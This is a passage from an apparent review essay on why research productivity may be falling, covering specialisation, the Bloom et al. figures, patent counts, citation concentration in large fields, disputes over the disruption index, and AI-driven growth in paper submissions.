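The test has limits. Borjas and Doran note that mathematicians in countries without émigrés could still have faced more competition for space in international journals. Japanese journals can also publish authors who live elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues partly dealt with the first problem by separately analysing Japanese journals outside a leading international ranking, which were less likely to attract Soviet authors. The extra growth in these journals was about 10 percent, though the estimate used only 1,237 papers. Competition therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, but Agrawal and colleagues accept that it may have contributed.

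### When do specialists do better than generalists?

The Soviet work helped some mathematicians much more than others. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who published in only one of the 33 subfields during the 1980s, and generalists as the 10 percent who spread their work most widely. They measured output by the number of papers, weighted by citations.

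After the collapse, the output of specialists relative to generalists fell by about 22 percent in the less affected areas and rose by roughly 43 percent in the most affected areas. Part of that rise came from generalists in the most affected areas, whose output fell by 37 percent relative to generalists in the less affected areas. The results also held for mathematicians in Japan.

Teodoridis and colleagues think that specialists do well when new results arrive quickly because specialists can be the first to understand and use them. When few new results arrive, specialists gradually run out of new combinations of ideas, and generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. Specialists can also get stuck in familiar methods. In a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people solved five puzzles that all had the same solution. None of them noticed that some later puzzles had a much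 simpler solution, but more than 60 percent of a group whom Luchins had warned to be careful did notice.

Here people specialise because so much knowledge is new, whereas in Jones's model they specialise because there is so much to know. Researchers broad enough to connect several fields would therefore have the least incentive to stay broad when those fields were producing the most results to connect.

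Other evidence on whether specialising benefits researchers is mixed. Nee and colleagues found that authors with more experience in a paper's subfield tended to get more citations, while breadth made no clear difference. According to the review in *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), sociologists who specialise publish more and earn more, but one analysis found that they were less likely to be promoted.

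Lin and colleagues found that generalists published fewer papers than specialists but were more likely to write highly disruptive ones. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the older work it built on. Late-career generalists were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers as specialists just starting out. Papers by all-generalist teams were also more disruptive than those by mixed or all-specialist teams, even when they cited the same number of fields.

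If breadth causes this advantage, a group of specialists cannot fully replace people who each know several fields. A causal effect would also support Jones's assumption that narrower people are less creative. But Lin and colleagues did not assign anyone to be a generalist, so people who can repeatedly succeed in new fields may have been unusually able to begin with.

### The sceptical case

In Jones's patent data, teams grew in every category of technology, and solo inventors switched fields less in nearly all of them. Some people doubt that knowledge accumulates as the theory requires, because new ideas often replace old ones. If new ideas were replacing old knowledge, they were not doing so fast enough to reverse either trend.

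The Soviet experiment is limited evidence against this objection because it concerns mathematics, where new knowledge mostly adds to the old. Mathematicians rarely discard a theorem once someone has proved it. In fields where new theories regularly replace earlier ones, the same amount of new work might have had less effect on teams.

Another objection is that academic institutions may be what delays researchers' careers. If reviewers favour established researchers, funders avoid risk and universities keep adding hurdles for young scientists, then researchers will begin independent work later, even if they have no more to learn. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) reports that nearly 18 percent of the lead researchers on grants from the US National Institutes of Health were 36 or younger in 1980, and only about 3 percent were in 2010. It names increasing specialisation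 as a very likely cause, but fiercer competition for grants could have had the same effect.

Institutions may encourage specialisation too. Specialists publish more papers, which helps them wherever committees count publications. Lin and colleagues also found that scientists tend to resemble their doctoral supervisors in how widely they range across fields, so one generation of specialists may train another.

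Problems in universities, however, do not explain well why teams grew among corporate inventors, and they do not explain at all why teams grew faster in Soviet-rich subfields from 1990 onwards. The institutional argument is stronger for training. Jones found that age at first patent rose outside universities as well, but rising incomes could have caused that by allowing people to study for longer. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how long mathematicians trained, so the Soviet experiment cannot settle the question. Growing knowledge has probably made teams larger and people more specialised in at least one field, but no comparable evidence shows that it makes people train longer.

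Sceptics also argue that specialisation need not hold anyone back, because people can buy products that draw on other specialists' knowledge. A software entrepreneur can use a laptop without learning to design its chip, and a biologist can use an electron microscope she could not build. Author lists omit the microscope's designers, so team sizes understate how much researchers depend on one another. Team sizes may also overstate how much specialisation hinders research, since using a microscope takes far less coordination than working with its designer.

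This is a fair criticism of measuring the harm from specialisation by team size alone. Jones did find that the time between an inventor's patents showed no clear trend, so as teams grew, each patent took up the time of more people, which is one way research productivity can fall. Also, people can buy knowledge only after somebody has turned it into a product, so Hoff and Mazor could buy a computer but not the design for a chip that did not exist yet.

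## Are ideas getting harder to find?

If each invention takes more people than the last, a country needs ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Most of the American evidence since the 1930s fits this pattern. But American firms also get more patents per dollar of research than they did in the 1970s, so the problem may arise after people have the ideas.

### Growth per researcher

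Research productivity is the rate of improvement in a technology or economy divided by the effective number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it in several industries and in the American economy as a whole, and the *American Economic Review* published the work in 2020. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge.) They start from a simple piece of accounting:

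growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If growth stays at 2 percent a year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity must have halved. This calculation does not show why productivity fell.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs 60 people and spends the rest on equipment. Less able researchers usually earn less, so they add less to the total.

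Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year, which they treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. The average decline was 6.8 percent a year, which means productivity halved roughly every ten years.

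The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. A narrow definition of chip research gives an 8-fold fall and a broad one gives a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's spending would give a 347-fold fall, but Intel had just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

The other cases show a similar pattern, with some exceptions.

| Case | Period | Rise in effective researchers | Change in research productivity |
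|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold fall |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold fall |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold fall |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 2- to 11-fold | between a 1.7-fold rise and a 4-fold fall |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold fall |
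| Sales of 469 listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold fall |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall |

For crops, the larger increases in the number of researchers come from counting only work on better seeds, and the smaller ones from also counting work on pesticides and herbicides. Cotton research became more productive by the wider count.

Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. There were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research in a field can become more productive for a while.

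The evidence from firms is weaker because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. Bloom and colleagues also left out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, though the result held when they relaxed this rule.

For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in researchers, and less than a factor of two comes from slower growth. At that pace, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

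The industry and economy-wide figures make up for each other's weaknesses. The economy-wide figures count against the possibility that each technology runs out of improvements while inventors keep opening up new technologies, because growth in the whole economy should then have kept up with research. The industry figures count against the possibility that researchers have simply spread out over more products, because the number working on corn or chips should then not have risen so much.

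The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review by Matt Clancy in What's New Under the Sun, reports a similar decline among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms. Results for individual Japanese industries were mixed.

### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, so the first doubling added about 2,300 more. After 21 doublings a chip would have about 4.8 billion, and the next doubling would add another 4.8 billion. Eighteen times as many researchers would be adding two million times as many transistors. Productivity, measured in transistors added per researcher, would have risen more than 100,000-fold.

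DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objected to an early draft, calling it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the baseline. Clancy illustrates the problem with cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their growth rate falls from 10 percent when they have 10 recipes to 1 percent when they have 100, even though inventing recipes has not become any harder.

Bloom and colleagues accept part of this. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, and they say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose this definition because many theories of growth predict that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. As an economy advances, its researchers have better equipment and more knowledge, so each should achieve more. Chip designers, for instance, use computers that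 run on earlier designers' chips. That help was evidently not enough to keep chips improving at 35 percent a year without more people.

The objection also matters much less outside the chip industry. Crop yields about doubled, so measuring corn in bushels instead of percentages would turn a 12-fold fall into roughly a 6-fold one. Productivity in the whole economy grew by about 1.5 percent a year, which roughly tripled it between the 1930s and the 2000s, so counting absolute gains would reduce the 41-fold fall to about 14-fold. The medical figures fall even though they already use absolute numbers of drugs and years of life.

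Clancy considers another objection, that researchers have turned to goals the figures don't measure, such as developing crops that survive drought. He doubts this could explain the whole decline. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share of it aimed at raising yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent.

Bloom and colleagues found that chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case they could compare. For each 1 percent improvement in chip density, research productivity fell by only 0.2 percent. In the whole economy, it fell by 3.4 percent for each 1 percent improvement. Research productivity in chips still dropped quickly because firms kept hiring more researchers to meet the demand for faster computers.

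### More patents per dollar, but less growth

Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first released in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues instead counted patents as ideas, so they could ask separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They linked patents to census records covering nearly all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

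Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase came with about 4.6 percent more. These are correlations within firms over time, so they do not prove that the spending caused the patents.

Fort and colleagues then tested whether firms were getting fewer patents than expected from their research inputs. They ran 18 versions of the test, using different measures of patents and inputs, and found a clear long-term decline in only two. But one of those two was the most direct comparison, between ordinary patents and research spending.

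The results depend a good deal on which firms are studied. Patents per research dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied. But listed companies' share of American patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share dropped from over 70 percent to 30 percent. Studies limited to either group therefore miss a growing part of American invention.

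Different inflation adjustments do not explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending using consumer prices, which they consider the more cautious choice. If they had divided by skilled wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, their measure of research inputs would have grown more slowly, because those wages rose faster than consumer prices. Patents per unit of research would then have risen even more.

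The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. What fell was the growth left over after accounting for patents and for the size and age of firms. It rose until the early 1990s, then declined until it was about where it had started. (Part of the peak is artificial, because the census of businesses added finance in 1992.)

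Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding firms back. One possible cause is that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. But the leftover growth includes the effects of everything the analysis did not measure, so its decline does not identify the cause, which could even be a shortage of ideas that nobody patents.

Their results also lend some support to Bloom and colleagues. Research spending roughly tripled over the period, yet patents predicted between 1 and 4 percentage points of sales growth in each five-year stretch, with no upward trend. If research had remained as effective at raising growth, that contribution should have roughly tripled too. Growth per unit of research therefore seems to have fallen even in their data, which is what Bloom and colleagues mean by falling research productivity.

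Fort and colleagues offer several reasons why the contribution did not rise. Innovation comes in bursts. American firms increasingly manufacture abroad, and the data cover only sales by their American establishments. Finally, a firm's first patent counts as a huge percentage increase in its stock of patents, which later patents can't match.

Much of the conflict comes from defining an idea in two different ways. Clancy's cooks would show no decline in recipes per cook, which is similar to how Fort and colleagues count patents, but a steep decline in the growth rate of recipes, which is what Bloom and colleagues would measure. Bloom and Charles Jones both gave Fort and colleagues comments on their paper, but neither appears to have published a reply.

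### How good a measure are patents?

Patent counts leave out inventions that firms keep secret, and they give trivial and revolutionary patents equal weight. To account for differences in quality, Fort and colleagues also counted how often other firms cited the patents and how many patents were "breakthroughs", meaning that their wording was unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar, though breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period and then fell most of the way back.

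*The Creativity Decline* (Kalyani, 2024) gives the best reason to distrust rising patent counts. Kalyani split the text of 4.9 million patents into two-word technical phrases and measured each patent's creativity as the share of its phrases that had not appeared in any patent in the previous five years. Between 1981 and 2015, patents per head doubled, but creativity by this measure fell by 47 percent. Among listed manufacturers, only the most creative tenth of patents were associated with faster productivity growth.

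Creative patents per head rose and fell nationally with productivity growth, but total patents did not. The St. Louis Fed's *The Innovation Puzzle* reports the same pattern in computer manufacturing, where creative patents rose by 70 percent in the 1980s and 1990s and then fell by 30 percent, while total patents kept rising.

Creativity and breakthrough scores can move in opposite directions because a breakthrough score depends partly on what other inventors do afterwards. A patent in a popular field may be followed by many similar ones even if its own contribution was modest. Kalyani's measure, however, would miss an invention that combines familiar components in a new and valuable way without using any new vocabulary.

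Fort and colleagues reply to such worries that if patents had come to represent less innovation, their link to growth should have weakened. This is reasonable, but a firm that expects to grow may also file more patents, which would create a link even if the patents added little. Patents per dollar are therefore weak evidence that ideas are as easy to find as before, but stronger evidence that research laboratories have not become anything like 10 or 20 times less effective at producing things worth patenting.

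### Three explanations for slow growth

Three things could explain why growth has not kept up with research: people have used up the easy ideas, researchers' expertise has become narrower, or firms and markets turn fewer good ideas into growth. All three may be true at once. National growth figures can't separate them, and in Benjamin Jones's growth formula, a shortage of easy ideas and narrower expertise can produce exactly the same growth rate.

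Markets directly affect productivity figures, so changes in markets, rather than a shortage of ideas, may explain slower productivity growth. Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) describes work by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who find that slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to their competitors can account for most signs of a less dynamic economy. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites research showing that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share. This shift slows productivity growth across the economy even if inventors are doing as well as ever.

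Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) give a different reason in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s, but they think innovations also became obsolete sooner because rivals' research improved. For example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program launched in 1979, soon had more than 18 rivals and lost its lead to Lotus after 1983. When firms replace one another's products this quickly, some of a firm's research offsets its losses from obsolescence instead of adding to its productivity. Ando and colleagues infer part of the rise in obsolescence by ruling out other explanations for the high returns.

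Bloom and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2017, that established firms might be doing more "defensive" research to protect their position, which would lower growth per researcher even if good ideas were plentiful.

The best way to test the market explanation is to measure ideas before they reach a market. Crop yields on farms, for example, depend on whether farmers buy the new seeds. If yields in research trials had kept pace with research spending while yields on farms had not, adoption would be the problem. Transistor density and drug approvals are measured closer to the laboratory, and research productivity fell by both measures, though regulation may have slowed drug approvals.

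Markets are also unlikely to explain the full decline since the 1930s. Even if we measure absolute gains, markets would need to have become about 14 times worse at using ideas. They could more plausibly explain the slowdown since the early 2000s, which was much smaller and came when the growth not explained by patents was falling.

It is harder to tell a shortage of easy ideas from a loss of breadth. New fields often give research a temporary boost, as the personal computer and the internet seem to have done for breakthrough patents. The boost may fade because researchers use up the field's easy ideas. It may also fade because the field grows. The first researchers have little to learn and can master all of it, but later ones know only a part.

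It would be more useful to compare broad and narrow researchers working on the same problem at the same time. Both groups would have the same ideas left to find, so if the broad researchers did much better, that would suggest narrowness makes researchers less productive. The two groups would also need to be equally able, which existing studies of specialists and generalists can't guarantee. Another test would be to track research productivity after a textbook or tool cuts the time needed to learn a field. Productivity should recover if narrowness is the problem, but improve much less if people have used up the easy ideas.

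The evidence from Soviet mathematics shows that new knowledge can make people specialise, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in research productivity this explains. The rise in patents per dollar seems to conflict with Benjamin Jones's finding that each patent takes more inventor time. Both can be true, because research budgets cover equipment, support staff and failed projects as well as inventors, and firms may now patent a larger share of what they discover.

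Kalyani suggests that inventors' age partly explains the slowdown in productivity. Inventors are about three times as likely to file a creative patent at the start of their careers as they are later. The share of patents from first-time inventors fell from about 50 percent in 1980 to 27 percent in 2016. In Kalyani's model, slower population growth accounts for 30 percent of the slowdown. Longer training could worsen the shortage of new inventors, but Kalyani did not test that.

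### What machine researchers would add

If people are using up the easy ideas, more researchers would speed up growth, but the effect would fade. Bloom and colleagues describe this with a model that, in slightly different notation, is

growth rate = c × S / A^d

Here S is the effective number of researchers, A is the level of technology, c is a constant and d measures how quickly returns diminish. For the whole economy, d is about 3.4.

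If machines suddenly multiplied the number of effective researchers by ten, and the number then stayed the same, productivity growth would jump from 1.5 to 15 percent a year. It would then decline as ideas became harder to find, returning to 1.5 percent after about 18 years. By then productivity would have roughly doubled, which would have taken about 45 years at the old rate. To keep growth high, the number of machine researchers would have to keep rising.

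For chips, where d is only 0.2, density could increase 100,000-fold before growth fell back to its earlier rate. Both calculations assume that ten times as many researchers produce ten times as many ideas, with no duplication and no waiting for experiments.

If narrow expertise is the main problem, one AI system that knew many fields would help more than a million additional narrow specialists.

If the problem is in markets, extra ideas would help the economy less than we would expect from the number of researchers. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes this argument, drawing on work by Fort and colleagues, one of whom works at the group. The possible obstacles it lists include the slow spread of knowledge, fewer start-ups as the labour force grows more slowly, and politically connected incumbents. A machine that designs a better product does not by itself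 remove any of these. But Fort and colleagues found that firms with more patents still grew faster, so machine researchers could help the firms that used them even if the benefits spread slowly to everyone else.

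## What happens to new ideas when a field publishes more than anyone can read?

A new idea can also fail because the people who could use it never notice it. As a field publishes more papers, each researcher can read a smaller share of them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this slows progress, because researchers in very large fields keep citing the same famous papers and new ones have difficulty becoming well known. The citation pattern is clear, but the evidence that good ideas are being lost is weaker. Language models have added to the concern by helping researchers write more papers.

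### How a flood of papers could hide a good one

One of the two mechanisms Chu and Evans describe starts with overloaded readers. Reviewers with too many papers to judge each on its merits need a shortcut, and an easy one is to ask how each paper relates to the canon, the small set of works that nearly everyone in a field cites and builds on. A paper that resembles nothing familiar takes longer to understand than one that extends a famous method, so reviewers are less likely to accept it and readers are less likely to cite it. Authors therefore present their work as an addition to something well known, and avoid ideas that they couldn't present that way.

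The other mechanism is competition between new ideas. In a small field, an idea can spread gradually as a few people try it and cite it, and readers of their papers follow the references back. If hundreds of other ideas arrive in the meantime, each may win a few followers without becoming known to the whole field. Chu and Evans compare this to sand falling on a pile. A single grain can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile if the grains fall slowly, but if they fall quickly, the small slides interfere with one another and no grain can move more than its own neighbourhood.

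The first part of integration is choosing which results matter. Both mechanisms would make that harder, even for people who share a specialism and have no trouble understanding one another.

### Citations in small and large fields

To test the argument, Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year.

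They first measured how unequally papers share citations, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper gets them all. In the largest fields it was about 0.5, as high as for incomes in the most unequal countries.

As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most cited 1 percent of papers rose from 8.6 percent to 16.7 percent. The share going to the less cited half fell from 43.7 percent to a little over 20 percent, and it had fallen that far by the time the field reached 50,000 papers a year.

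Chu and Evans also ranked the 50 most cited papers in each field and correlated each year's ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and a correlation near 0 would mean the two rankings were almost unrelated. The table gives their estimates for a small field and a large one.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top 50 and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
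| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | 49% | 13% |
| Papers with a disruption score in the top 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The most cited papers in the largest fields kept their place because they received as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer each year, and those further down received about a quarter fewer.

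New papers also had a smaller chance of ever reaching the top 0.1 percent if they came out in the same year as many others. The few that succeeded in large fields did so almost at once, which does not look like an idea spreading from reader to reader. (The times in the table come from a trend line fitted to papers from 1980.)

By the estimates in the table, the large field produces about 600 highly disruptive papers a year and the small one about 88, even though the large field's percentage is lower. But the large field publishes 100 times as many papers and only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the measure is sound, this is another case of falling output per unit of research effort, like the ones Bloom and colleagues found in industry.

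### Is size really the cause?

Large fields are usually old, and age could explain the same pattern. A young field might try many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, which then becomes its canon and attracts more researchers. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot directly rule this out, though they doubt that one early canon could guide a field well for many decades.

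They tried to separate the two. After they allowed for the calendar year and lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive top 50s by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would therefore raise it by 0.18, so size alone accounts for a little over a third of the 0.49 gap in the table.

Chance may explain some of the rest. In a small field, only a few citations may separate the papers in the top 50, and luck can easily reorder them. In a large field the gaps are wider, so the ranking would be steadier even if researchers were just as open to new work.

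Better evidence that a field's size affects citations comes from following individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field published ten times as many papers, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the most cited 0.1 percent of papers. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when the author started out. In the response to Soviet mathematics, by contrast, established researchers barely narrowed their work, and most of the change came from newcomers. Researchers in electrical engineering seem to change their reading habits in mid-career, as we would expect if they are coping with overload.

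Even so, citations are only a rough sign of attention. People read papers they never cite, and cite some papers because a reviewer expects it. A field that grew by adding weak papers would also show many of the same patterns, even if no good idea went unnoticed. The average new paper would be less likely to become famous, and the best papers would receive a larger share of citations. To show that good ideas get lost, researchers would need a way to judge papers that doesn't depend on citations.

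The definition of a field also matters. An electrical engineer who works on antennas does not try to read 100,000 papers a year, and may belong to a community that publishes 1,000. Progress could be healthy in hundreds of such communities while the works they all cite stay the same. Chu and Evans acknowledge this possibility but reply that their fields match the divisions between journals and between university departments. But if small communities are the solution, they are also an example of the specialisation that makes it hard to see what neighbouring communities are doing.

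### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Disruption is the most disputed of these measures. The usual version is the CD index, which sorts later papers into three groups:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

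In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that average disruptiveness scores had fallen steeply since the middle of the 20th century. According to The Economist, the finding came up in congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues attributed the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score. The 2023 analysis included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with perfect scores, but a bug in the plotting software kept them from showing in the charts.

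Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that had perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Such entries became less common over time, which pulled the average down. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics took their 100 papers from a different database, with about three times as many entries that list no references. A fifth of the entries that Park and colleagues could identify in it were not research, and some were Captain Underpants children's books. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database that Park and colleagues had used, which listed references for 45 of them.

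They then applied the critics' correction for missing references to their own data. Average scores for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Scores cluster so tightly that a rise of that size would move a middle-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. Correcting for missing references is a fairer test than throwing out every perfect score, which also removes real discoveries that had nothing to cite. Their examples include Dennis Gabor's invention of holography.

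*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique's title was now more cautious: faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from his Brussels university, VUB, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raise a problem in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that correcting the records would not solve. As researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists, older works collect more citations, and R grows. If R in the example above rose from 2 to 32, the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.1, even though just as many people had abandoned the older work. Park and colleagues answer that a version of the index without R also falls. But longer reference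 lists can raise B too, so the two sides still disagree about how much adjustment is enough.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline. The team includes Park, Leahey and Funk. Many of the studies use the same index and databases, so they could share the same faults. Studies that don't rely on citations are more informative. One used the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Exceptions included AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014. Another study on the list found that highly disruptive papers had become a smaller share of the total, but their number had stayed about the same for six decades.

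A more basic objection is that the disruption index may not measure disruption. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) examined data that Cui and colleagues had used in *Science* to link disruption to scientists' ages. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may come from citing habits in small or poorly funded research systems, for example if researchers there cite local work instead of the international literature. The same doubt applies to Lin and colleagues' finding that generalists write more disruptive papers.

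Average disruption scores probably fell, but nobody has established by how much, or that lower scores mean fewer breakthroughs. Chu and Evans's results on disruption are therefore their least secure. Their findings about unequal citations and stable rankings do not use these scores.

### What language models do to the number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million papers posted between 2018 and mid-2024 on three sites where researchers share work before peer review. They looked for statistical traces of AI writing in the abstracts and compared each author's output before and after their first paper with such traces. Output rose, relative to similar authors who did not seem to use AI, by 36 percent on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, by 53 percent on the biology site and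 by 60 percent on the social science site. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most time from help with English.

These figures may overstate the effect. The researchers could only detect that someone had started using AI when that person posted a paper, which is more likely during a productive spell. But the models of 2024 were far less capable than today's, so the effect may be larger now.

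AI also made papers harder to judge by their writing. Among papers without traces of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with traces, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They worry that editors who can no longer use good writing as a clue will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would be another shortcut of the kind Chu and Evans describe, and it would favour people who are already well known.

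After adopting AI, authors cited slightly newer works with about 2 percent less citation impact. This gives some reason for optimism, because AI did not seem to push them towards established, heavily cited works. However, University of Chicago researchers have found that AI narrows what scientists collectively pay attention to.

The number of papers has grown much faster since that study ended. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled over the first eight years, then nearly doubled again in the next two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI and notes that each author is submitting more.

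Conferences have grown even faster. ICLR had 7,243 submissions in 2024 and 19,525 in 2026, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) expects more than 60,000 for 2027. AI research was booming anyway, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that such counts do not prove that automation caused the growth. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, or about four each. With the same number of reviews per paper and per reviewer, the conference would need about 55,000 reviewers for 60,000 papers.

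New ideas are easier to find if the extra papers come from extra people. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a simulated research community in which each reviewer's workload stayed at about two reviews a year as the number of researchers grew. When authors instead kept resubmitting rejected papers, the workload rose to 6.6 reviews a year, because the number of papers grew without any new reviewers. An author who uses AI to write three papers instead of one adds to the workload in the same way.

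In October 2026 arXiv responded by limiting each person to two submissions a month. Avasthi (2026) objects that the speed of science should not depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, since people working with AI can now get from a question to a result in days. The limit did not reduce the total at first. There were 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

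*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes that every submission name one of its authors as a reviewer, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions named no author as a reviewer. The rule would help less if many papers named the same few people.

### Could more papers mean less progress?

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it could. The numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially, but breakthroughs have not kept pace, which they call the production-progress paradox. If universities reward people for the number of papers they publish, a tool that makes papers easier to write will mostly produce more papers. It will also add errors, because researchers can now use methods and write software that they don't understand well enough to check. Readers then have to search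 through more bad papers to find the good ones.

One reply is that the paradox may be smaller than it looks. Some of the evidence for it comes from the disputed disruption scores, and American firms get more patents per research dollar than they used to. If the number of breakthroughs stayed constant while the number of papers grew, that would be wasteful, but it would not be a slowdown.

Another reply is that AI can help people read as well as write. It could search and summarise the literature and flag mistakes, and some conferences already use it to review papers. How much this helps depends on whether the tools can identify an important idea that resembles nothing in the canon, a task that overloaded human reviewers do badly.

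Chu and Evans's own estimates also suggest that volume had only a modest effect in the past. With age taken into account, doubling the number of papers would raise the correlation between successive top 50s by less than 0.03. But fields that doubled in the past did so largely because more people joined them, and those people read papers as well as writing them. If the next doubling comes from the same people writing twice as much, each paper will have half as many potential readers, and the past may be a poor guide.

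## What does it cost institutions to combine knowledge across disciplines?

A researcher who notices a useful result in another field still has to combine it with her own work, and often needs a colleague from that field to do it. Studies of joint projects, scientific careers and grant applications all find drawbacks to combining fields, though most of those measured are modest. Universities and funders cause some of these drawbacks and could reduce them. Others are harder to avoid because they arise from having to learn unfamiliar material.

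### How coordination cost limits specialisation

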